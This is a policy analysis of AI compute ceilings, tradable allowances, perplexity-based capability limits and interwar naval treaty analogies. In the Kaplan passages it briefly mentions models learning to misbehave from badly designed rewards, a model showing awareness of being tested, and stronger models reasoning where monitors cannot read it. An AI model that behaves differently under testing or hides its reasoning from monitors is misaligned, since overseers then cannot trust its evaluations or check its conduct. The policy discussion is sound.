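Suppose the ceiling is $10^{26}$ FLOP and a developer builds one model in three stages. Pretraining uses $8 \times 10^{25}$, continued training uses $7 \times 10^{25}$, and reinforcement learning uses $4 \times 10^{25}$. Three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute produces attempts, and the rest adjusts the model. Before continued training, an older model also uses $2 \times 10^{25}$ to write synthetic data for that stage.

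| What the rule counts | Figure to compare with the ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | $8 \times 10^{25}$ (the largest stage) | Complies |
| All adjustments to the model, added up | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | Over the limit during continued training |
| The same, plus attempts in reinforcement learning | $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ | Over the limit during continued training |
| The same, plus synthetic data | $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ | At the limit before continued training begins |

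Depending on the rule for what counts as one run, the same model is either well within the limit or more than twice the permitted size. The developer needs allowances for $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP whichever rule applies.

Counting each stage of training as a separate run would defeat a two-tier design, because a developer could buy more allowances and use them to train in more stages. With allowances for $10^{27}$ FLOP, it could train one model in ten consecutive stages of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which would amount to the giant run that the ceiling was meant to prevent. In the four-developer market, Developer 1 wanted a run of 36 units under a ceiling of 16. It could split the run into stages of 16, 16 and 4, and the price, the runs and the gains from trade would return to their free-trade values.

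A smaller version of this problem could arise under MIRI's Article IV. Models trained before the agreement stay legal even if they are far above the ceiling, and developers may keep improving them, but the text prohibits "any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP". Unless the definition of a run adds successive rounds together, ten rounds at that limit could add $10^{24}$ FLOP of training to an old frontier model. The treaty's agency could refuse to approve these rounds, since developers must report every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. But if it neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days, the run counts as approved.

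Cumulative counting is the better rule, though it gives each model a lifetime compute budget. Once a model reaches the ceiling, its developer cannot train it on new events or make safety fixes that require training, and would have to train a new model from scratch. An exemption for small fixes would help, provided that those fixes have their own cumulative limit.

The rule also has to cover several models built from the same pretraining run. Suppose a developer pretrains one model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and makes ten specialised versions, each with $10^{25}$ more. Each version has a history of $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and complies with the ceiling. The ten histories add up to $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but the developer used only $1.8 \times 10^{26}$, because every history includes the shared pretraining. The allowance ledger should therefore count that pretraining only once, even though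 it counts in full towards each version's ceiling.

### How the European Union counts

The European Union already counts training compute cumulatively, though it uses the total to assign duties rather than to cap training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total, and providers of such models have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The law's preamble includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life. All three stages in the example would therefore count together.

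A different rule applies when another company does the later work. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a separate company had done the reinforcement learning in the example, it would not have become a provider, because the $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP it used would have been about a quarter of the original compute.

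That is a sensible way to spare small companies the paperwork of a large laboratory, but it would leave a gap in a ceiling. If four companies in turn each increased a model's total compute by just under a third, the model would end with about three times its original compute, and none of them would count as having made a new model. A ceiling therefore needs a running total that stays with the model when it changes hands. It also has to count compute by model rather than by site or company, because several holders could otherwise pool their allowances in one distributed run.

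### Proving a total and proving a history

Checking an allowance ledger requires different evidence from checking a ceiling. For the ledger, an inspector needs to know how many chips a developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran. Rough figures are enough, because the regulator can charge each site as if it ran at full capacity unless the owner proves that some chips were idle.

The inspector can infer little from these figures about the size of any run. At the speed MIRI assumes, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a month. That could be one run at more than twice a ceiling of $10^{26}$, or 26 runs that each use a tenth of the ceiling. The inspector has to find out which jobs contributed to which model, including jobs at other sites and in earlier years. A model is also a file that anyone can copy, so one developer could train it up to the ceiling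 and send it to another for more training. The ledger would then show two customers who each stayed within their allowances.

MIRI's inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and they would have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips is available. This check helps with pretraining but less with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where most of the work is running a model. Article IV would therefore also require developers to submit their training code and an estimate of total FLOP before they start, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and hand over saved copies of the model on request.

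With saved copies of the model, an inspector could rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training and check that it turns one copy into the next. The inspector could also choose the random numbers from which the model starts, to ensure that no earlier training is hidden. Both checks would be expensive for frontier models and would expose valuable secrets. Laboratories usually hide even their models' compute totals from competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under the interwar treaties, navies misreported the size of their ships, which are much easier to measure than a model's training history.

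A high ceiling reduces this work. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so inspectors could ignore small chip owners who train models from scratch and concentrate on large sites and on transfers of existing models. At $10^{24}$ they would have to watch far more people. MIRI accepts that burden because it wants a wide margin of safety, but a two-tier design with a ceiling near today's frontier would need detailed histories from a few dozen developers at most.

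### Keeping the number up to date

A ceiling near today's frontier has a different weakness, because some models that advance the frontier fall below it. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, and in many cases far less. A ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have prevented Grok 4 but allowed most of these Claude models.

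Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. backslashN, who started the thread, still thinks the disclosure is very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, including Plan A, because smaller and less visible clusters may soon be enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on the same day, in reply to an OpenAI proposal for a different kind of limit. According to 机器之心, he writes that algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning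 all need so much of it. If he is right, the aggregate cap would do more to slow progress than the ceiling, and who bought the allowances would matter a great deal.

A ceiling in FLOP also favors the developer with the best algorithms, which can get the most capable model out of the permitted compute. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, so it might lose less than they would from a common ceiling. But its recent lobbying would not obviously serve that interest. Since June 2026 it has recommended regulating large developers' models from $10^{25}$ FLOP, compared with $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it expects the lower threshold would cover more of its own models.

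MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only methods from an approved list, so a discovery made after the agreement could not legally make a permitted run more powerful. Without such restrictions, someone would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve.

A formula could lower the ceiling automatically, for instance by dividing it by three each year. A ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP would fall to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years. But if algorithms improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, a run at the new ceiling would match a run of $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP at the start, eleven times the original ceiling. The strongest legal model would become much more capable even though the ceiling had fallen.

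How fast a ceiling weakens may also depend on how high it is. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10 percent at $10^{20}$ FLOP and fourfold at $10^{25}$. A low ceiling would therefore weaken more slowly than measurements from the largest runs suggest, and a regulator who relied on those measurements could lower the ceiling too fast.

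Article IV lets a Technical Secretariat change the thresholds under a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty. Trading makes the choice of who revises them more sensitive, because states that sell allowances would lose revenue each time the ceiling tightened, and the largest developer may have its own reasons to prefer a high ceiling. A technical body that holds no allowances and revises the ceiling on published dates would be less exposed to both interests and less likely to leak news that moves the allowance price.

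### Limiting capability instead of compute

OpenAI's proposal would avoid much of this by measuring the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity and recommended it as a basis for shared safety standards. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to what comes next. If it gives the $i$-th token in a test text the probability $p_i$, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

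$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability is a floor on perplexity.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not give its level, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

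Perplexity is attractive for a two-tier design because it is measured on the model itself, so a pretrained model has the same score whether its developer trained it in one stage or ten. Better algorithms also lower the score, so no one has to revise a formula to account for them. Developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which partly answers MIRI's worry that they discover capability too late. But each test needs the same text and comparable methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) is generally favourable but warns that differences in how models divide text into tokens make scores hard to compare across laboratories.

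Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it misses reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he uses, with capability measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
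| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (the plausible range is 35 to 75 percent). A perplexity limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading laboratories, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into later training.

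The relationship between loss and capability is also unstable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. General capability scores did not accelerate as much. Regulators could therefore misjudge how much capability the next permitted reduction in loss would add.

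Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the score look worse. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a laboratory could change the end of pretraining to raise the loss without making the final product worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch anything so crude, but think it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as cheating. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, so a perplexity limit would require much of the same intrusive inspection as a run ceiling.

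Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He reports that Anthropic's larger pretrained models did better on its alignment tests, where lower scores are better, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries about stronger pretrained models because they can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

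He would instead keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test models before release. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit alone as a start, but they worry that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms and hold them in reserve, so capability could jump if the limit were loosened or broken.

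None of these proposals includes tradable allowances. If regulators replaced the run ceiling with a perplexity limit, the largest developer could keep buying allowances and use them for reinforcement learning on a model already at the limit. In the four-developer market, that would be like giving Developer 1 a second project with no size ceiling. Sellers would keep their largest buyer, and whoever bought the most compute could still end up with the most capable models.

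## Tradable compute permits proposed in 2026

OpenAI's perplexity proposal would limit capability without any trade in compute, while *AI 2040: Plan A* combines a capability limit with compute trading. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A in July 2026 as a year-by-year story of how governments could handle advanced AI well. Plan A comes with more than a dozen policy supplements, but it is not a draft treaty, and its rules are looser than MIRI's.

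Three other proposals from 2026 contain parts of a two-tier design. Christoph would require more permits for riskier training runs. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would let companies trade allowances for inference but would not cover training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, would fix how each company divides its compute between research and other work.

| Scheme | What companies trade | What no purchase can change | What can still concentrate |
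|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Permits to build chips and robots | A capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together | Chips, robots and copies of the best legal models |
| Risk-weighted permits | Permits for high-stakes training runs | The total supply of permits | The largest runs, and who conducts them |
| Inference-only allowances | Allowances for serving customers | Nothing that affects training | Training compute of every kind |
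| Minimum shares | Nothing, though companies can still buy or rent chips | The smallest share of compute for customers and for published safety research | Total compute, and research compute along with it |

### Permits to build chips and robots

A market in compute permits needs a reliable register of chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but is not one of its named authors, describes how the United States and China create one in the scenario. They take joint control of new chips at the few factories that make them, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Plan A estimates that this would catch 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian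 Surveillance State*, the rules mainly concern AI chips such as the H100, not phones or laptops.

By the early 2030s, AI systems in the scenario can run factories that build more chips and robots. To keep this growth manageable, countries confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and cap growth in their total production of robots and compute at fourfold a year. Companies bid for building permits within that limit and may trade them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, give a stricter limit of one doubling a year, which would allow eightfold growth over three years instead of 64-fold.

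In the scenario, the US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute, almost 2,900 times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Demand still exceeds supply by so much that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the government sold all 80 million robot permits in one year at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of roughly 350 million Americans.

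That is close to the $45,000 "Citizen's Dividend" paid in 2032 in the scenario, though Alexander puts the first payment at $25,000 in 2033. The dividend tracks compute production, and Alexander says it reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income. They expect it to be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income comes from owning physical capital such as chips and robots. The variance of people's incomes is then proportional to

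$$(1-\tau)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the share of capital income that the tax takes. Permits equivalent to a 50 percent tax would therefore cut the variance by three quarters, but the same few owners would still hold the chips.

To spread ownership, they instead favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. They warn that it would lose its effect on inequality if people could sell or accumulate stakes. Under free trade, an equal initial distribution of permits would likewise become unequal once large buyers started buying them.

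The dividend also gives voters a financial interest in the size of the cap. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so most people would depend heavily on a payment that rises with compute production. A government that tightened the cap for safety would be asking them to accept a smaller increase.

### A ceiling on capability

Plan A's fixed limit applies to what AI systems can do. Alexander calls it a "moving capabilities ceiling", which both countries raise together and at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when it is at about the level of the best human experts. Rodriguez and Cox add that the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to make more capable systems safe.

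This is very different from a limit on run size. The scenario's governments try to make most progress come from additional training compute, because better algorithms are information and spread easily. A run ceiling would block their preferred route to progress. The building cap would hardly restrict runs either. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a developer using 1 percent of the 2032 US cap for a month could complete a run of $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 260 times the size of Grok 4's.

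Plan A sets some fixed totals for how companies use compute, but their purpose is privacy. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) lists them. Consumers worldwide could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with a guarantee that nobody stores their conversations, and 100 million with a probabilistic version of that guarantee. Another 100 billion would come with no guarantee. These totals determine how much activity governments can inspect, and a single company could provide most of it.

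The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, even though the systems that run on them get no smarter. Rodriguez and Cox describe AI workers that resemble human experts but are cheaper and faster, and whose number doubles once or twice a year. A company that buys more permits cannot legally build a more capable model, but it can run more copies of the best legal one, so the largest companies would have good reason to keep buying permits.

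The growing stock of chips is also a danger if the agreement fails. If the stock quadrupled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after five years, and companies freed from the capability ceiling could use all of it in a race. Tom Davidson has compared this stock to dry tinder. A ceiling on training runs would have the same weakness, since it would also leave the chips in place. An agreement that limited chip production more tightly would leave fewer chips for a race.

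### Why more companies might reach the frontier

The permit rule states no maximum for one company, and selling to the highest bidder seems poorly suited to keeping large companies from getting larger. Kokotajlo is worried about concentration, though. The summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes the danger that one to three companies could take all the jobs while choosing their AI systems' values behind closed doors. In a reply to the critical essay, a Plan A co-author predicts that more companies, in more countries, would have frontier AI under the plan.

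The plan relies on other rules to produce that result. Under "total research transparency", companies publish their core algorithms, so those that have fallen behind can copy the leader's methods. The capability ceiling holds the leaders back while others catch up. According to Alexander, countries outside the original deal also receive data centres on their territory and access to the models in exchange for following the rules.

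Transparency could make a permit market less concentrated, but it could also reduce the gains from trade. In the four-developer market, the values of $v$ were 6, 3, 2 and 1, and Developer 1 ended up with 72 percent of the allowances under free trade. If published algorithms narrowed the values to 4, 3, 3 and 2, Developer 1's share would fall to 42 percent without any holding limit. The gains from trade would also fall, from 18 percent to under 3 percent, because developers with similar uses for compute have little reason to trade.

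But how much a company is willing to pay for compute also depends on its customers, its brand and its access to cheap capital, and publishing algorithms doesn't give its rivals any of these. Even if everyone could build equally good models, the company with the most users might still outbid the rest. The number of companies at the frontier can also make compute look more evenly distributed than it is. If ten companies reached the frontier and nine of them each had a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader would have 31 percent of the total.

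A commenter on the essay doubts that the rules for spreading power would survive. The commenter argues that for any such plan, there is a similar one that lets the governments and companies in charge keep more power, and they would have every reason to choose it. The Plan A author replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments would be much less bad than one dictator. That is true, but it justifies the consortium, not the permit market, where a limit on permit holdings would be easy to add.

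### Who sets the ceiling and the national caps

The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. It cites an example from the scenario's 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, so the US President calls Xi Jinping, and the two threaten and yell at each other until they agree to a ban. More generally, countries in the scenario ban a training practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

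An international agreement is supposed to reduce what the parties have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. In Plan A, the fallback is each side's ability to destroy the other's chips. The essay argues that it would be hard to agree on a tie-breaking rule, because any rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

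The Plan A author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The author thought research transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the status quo even if countries had to "muddle through" case by case. The critic was not persuaded that either government would sign on those terms. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, while evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

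A permit market would make this gap more expensive. A permit's value depends on what its owner may do with the chips, and a phone call between two presidents could change that overnight. Companies would bid less for permits or spend heavily to influence the call. A numerical ceiling on each training run, with published revision dates, would at least let them plan.

A separate dispute concerns how to set the first national caps. If every country's cap grows fourfold a year, the ratio between the American and Chinese caps stays at its first-year level. A baseline of existing chips would favour the United States, which has a significant lead in compute in the scenario's 2029. A baseline of existing robots would favour China, which the essay lists as the leader in both industrial and humanoid robots. Equal caps per person would give China about four times as much of both as the United States.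 Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

In a single international market, countries' initial shares would matter less for efficiency, because companies could buy permits wherever they were cheapest. Plan A divides each country's cap among companies, and if companies cannot trade permits across borders, trade cannot correct a bad division between countries. The proposed case-by-case approach helps little here, because governments can postpone a decision about continual learning until somebody invents it, but they need the caps before the first auction. They could leave robots out of the initial deal and start with chips, which are easier to define.

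### Permits weighted by risk

The permits Christoph proposed in February 2026 would cover much less activity. A regulator would define certain training runs as high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of capability, and would cap the total compute for those runs alone. Customer service and small experiments would need no permits. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their workloads to stay below the threshold. Under his scheme, that would exempt them from the cap as well as from any evaluation.

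A run of size $x$ would need $mx$ permits, where $m$ is a multiplier that independent evaluators set. Christoph gives no figures, but the four-developer market can supply some. Suppose there are 50 permits, and evaluators give Developer 1 a multiplier of 2 because its safeguards are weak. The others have a multiplier of 1. Developer 1 now expands its run until

$$\frac{v}{2\sqrt{x}} = mp.$$

The permit price falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but Developer 1 needs two permits for every unit, so it pays 0.80 per unit. Its run shrinks from 36 units to 14.1, below the 16-unit ceiling in the earlier example.

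However, if Developer 1 comes to value its run twice as highly, with $v = 12$, it outbids the others, buys 42 of the 50 permits and trains with 20.9 units. A ceiling of 16 units would have prevented this, whatever the developer was willing to pay. Multipliers make a very large run more expensive, but the only absolute limit is the supply of permits. A developer that bought all 50 could train with 25 units.

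The multiplier also reduces total compute. In the original case, the four developers use only 36 units, and total value falls to 40.0, less than they would produce without any trade. The regulator could restore total compute to 50 units by issuing about 70 permits. Total value would then be 47.2, compared with 45.5 under the fixed ceiling, but Developer 1's run would grow to 19.6 units. The extra value may justify the larger run if the regulator thinks danger rises gradually with size, but not if danger rises sharply near 16 units.

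Christoph wants to reward safety, and the reward in this example is large. If Developer 1 got its multiplier reduced from 2 to 1, it would be better off by 8.0, slightly more than the market's entire gains from trade. It would therefore have a strong incentive to improve its safeguards and an equally strong one to pressure the evaluators. It would also go back to a run of 36 units, so the scheme would permit the largest run when evaluators trusted the developer. Christoph compares this with banking, where regulators require more capital for riskier loans and face the same problems of measurement and gaming. He argues that an imperfect price is better than none.

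He would enforce the rules through random audits and escalating penalties rather than monitor every run in real time. If auditors checked one run in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what a developer saved by cheating. Audits could work for unpaid permits, since a regulator can collect the money later. They are less suitable for a run ceiling, because the oversized model would already exist by the time of the audit.

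Unlike Plan A, Christoph's proposal would use the auction revenue to pay for audits, evaluations and other safety work in countries that cannot afford them. Those countries would gain without having to sell allowances to a large developer, although their budgets would still depend on that developer's demand for allowances.

### Allowances for inference only

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, and the size of a training run matters less for those goals. They exempt training because they think capping all of a developer's compute would be unrealistic and would hold back leading research. Inference is also the main source of revenue for companies such as OpenAI, and Bornstein and Bedi cite research finding that it plays an outsized role in AI's emissions.

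Each company would receive free allowances, measured in units of electrical power, according to the formula

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i.$$

Here $O_i$ is the company's output in FLOP, $B$ is a benchmark for the power that each FLOP should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment that regulators could simply set to 1. If the company actually needs $E_i$ of power for each FLOP, its allowances cover

$$F_i = \frac{A_i}{E_i} = O_i \times C_i \times \frac{B}{E_i}.$$

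Suppose a company's output is $10^{27}$ FLOP and its adjustment is 1. If it needs 20 percent less power than the benchmark, it can keep its output the same and sell a fifth of its allowances, or expand to $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If it needs 25 percent more power, its allowances cover only $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and it has to buy more or cut back. It could also save unused allowances for later years.

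This formula rewards efficiency, but it is a weak limit on total compute, because the number of allowances rises as companies' output figures grow. Bornstein and Bedi point to the European carbon market, which measures output with a two-year rolling average. With a simple average like this, one extra FLOP this year would add half a FLOP to the company's output figure in each of the next two years. A company at the benchmark would eventually get back as many allowances as it had used, so it would have little reason to compute less. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use fewer FLOP under their scheme, but the proof covers only a single year in which the grant is already fixed.

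Large companies would also receive most of the free allowances. Bornstein and Bedi defend this as fair because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users to serve and a newer company such as Harvey AI has far fewer. They mention that regulators could set $C_i$ below 1 for a company that behaves monopolistically. The smaller grant would cost the company money, but in their model it would not reduce the company's compute use that year, because the size of a grant does not affect how much compute a company chooses to use.

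The exemption for training could make the largest runs more likely. Allowances would raise the cost of serving customers but not the cost of training, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to shift some to training. Reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data generation would probably be exempt too, since the scheme covers only inference for consumer use.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

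The AI Futures Project's August proposal would push compute in the opposite direction. It offers four tentative options for regulating American companies, and the second would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. Only 5 percent would remain for making models more capable, compared with the 50 percent in Gan's reference laboratory. (At a customer share of 100 percent, the rule becomes a pause, which is the group's first option.)

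The safety share would start much lower, at around 5 percent, while regulators learned whether it worked. A great deal of research improves both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code, so inspectors would not have to decide which kind of research it is. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Some benefit would remain, and the group assumes in its modelling that the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

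A laboratory could also exploit the customer share by selling compute to a friendly company, which would use it to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts and send them back. To prevent this, laboratories would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors with as much access as a senior employee would check compliance.

These minimum shares avoid having to count runs. A developer gains nothing by splitting its training into ten stages, because all ten come out of the same 5 percent. But the limit rises with the company's total compute. Five percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 87,000 H100s, enough to match Grok 4's training run in a little over two months. If OpenAI's compute then tripled every year, 5 percent of it would exceed the company's total 2025 stock in less than three years. The group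 proposes that regulators measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which brings back the problem of choosing a measure that developers cannot game.

Companies could not trade the shares, but they could buy or rent more chips. To add one unit of compute for capability research, a company would need to add 20 units in total, including 14 for customers and five for published safety research. That resembles a trading ratio of 20, but it is less severe because the 14 units earn money. The requirement might barely affect a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a newcomer with an excellent model and few customers would find it very hard to meet. Since the rule applies to frontier companies, it would start to constrain the newcomer just as it caught up.

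The AI Futures Project has a different objection to its own proposal, which is that fixed percentages slow progress most while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather delay progress later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the systems can help more with safety research. It would prefer outside assessors to estimate each company's risk, with a limit of perhaps 1 percent a month on the chance of an existential catastrophe. But a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, and minimum shares are harder to abuse because the same percentages apply to everyone.

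Minimum shares could also work alongside tradable allowances, although the group does not propose this. If every holder met the 70 and 25 percent minimums, capability research could use at most 5 percent of the aggregate cap, regardless of who bought the allowances. One company could still buy enough allowances to conduct most of that research, and it could put the full 5 percent of its allowances left for capability research into a single run.

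## Naval treaties: limits on each ship and on total tonnage

Nobody has tried the 2026 proposals on AI, but between the world wars the leading navies accepted limits on the size of each ship, the total size of a fleet, or both. The rules varied by class of ship and by year, which allows a rough comparison of these approaches.

| Treaty and ships | Limit on each new ship | Limit on each navy's total |
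|---|---|---|
| Washington 1922, battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Yes |
| Washington 1922, aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with two of up to 33,000 | Yes |
| Washington 1922, cruisers and smaller ships | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None |
| London 1930, cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 10,000 tons for cruisers, less for the others | Yes, for three of the five navies |
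| London 1936, all classes | 35,000 tons for battleships, 8,000 for most new cruisers | None |

The tons are units of displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.

### Battleships under both limits

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty limited total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Dividing each country's total by the limit per ship, as with the bound on ceiling-size runs, gives 15 ships of the largest size each for the United States and Britain,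 nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

The totals applied to replacement ships, so fleets moved towards them slowly. Britain could at first keep 580,450 tons, including the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well above the limit for new ships. With a few exceptions, navies could not start a new capital ship for ten years. They could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing one to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but most could not give it thicker side armour or bigger guns.

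The treaty also barred signatories from disposing of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" if it might then join a foreign navy. Without that ban, a navy above its tonnage limit could have given its surplus ships to an ally instead of scrapping them. Shipyards in the five signatory countries were also barred from building oversized warships for countries outside the treaty. A compute agreement would need a comparable rule for data centres that rent chips to customers in countries that had not joined.

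### Cruisers under a size limit alone

*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) describes how negotiators also tried and failed to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed limiting each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. This was easier to accept because the same limit applied to every country, so none had to agree on how many ships a rival deserved.

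Cruisers scouted for battle fleets, guarded convoys and attacked merchant ships. Before the treaty they normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. Afterwards, navies built many at the new limit of 10,000 tons. By November 1928 Britain had completed seven cruisers of this size and was building six more, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament (28 November 1928). The United States had completed none and was building eight. In April 1930 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, put the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns at 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan (Hansard, 30 April 1930). The American programme had reached 23.

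Britain moved furthest towards bigger guns. Hansard for 23 July 1930 shows that Britain had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918. Japan had laid down 13 and the United States eight, though the American ships belonged to a class designed before the treaty.

The limit only partly explains this. Fanning reports that American officers already wanted 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, partly because Britain's *Hawkins* class displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. They also wanted to offset Japan's lead in light cruisers. According to Hansard for 1 April 1925, Japan had laid down 19 cruisers of all kinds since the war, compared with Britain's five. The US Navy's senior advisory board doubted that Congress would pay for many small ships, which was another reason to make each one large. The same board advised Hughes on the limit, so it is not surprising that he proposed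 a size its members liked.

The 10,000-ton limit probably did stop cruisers from growing further, since American designers had already drawn up a 12,000-ton version. But it did not limit how many 10,000-ton ships a navy could build, and that number rose quickly. The total number of cruisers did not rise in the same way, and Britain's fell from 112 in 1914 to 51 in 1928 because it retired old ships much faster than it built new ones.

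### Totals for cruisers, with some room to exchange

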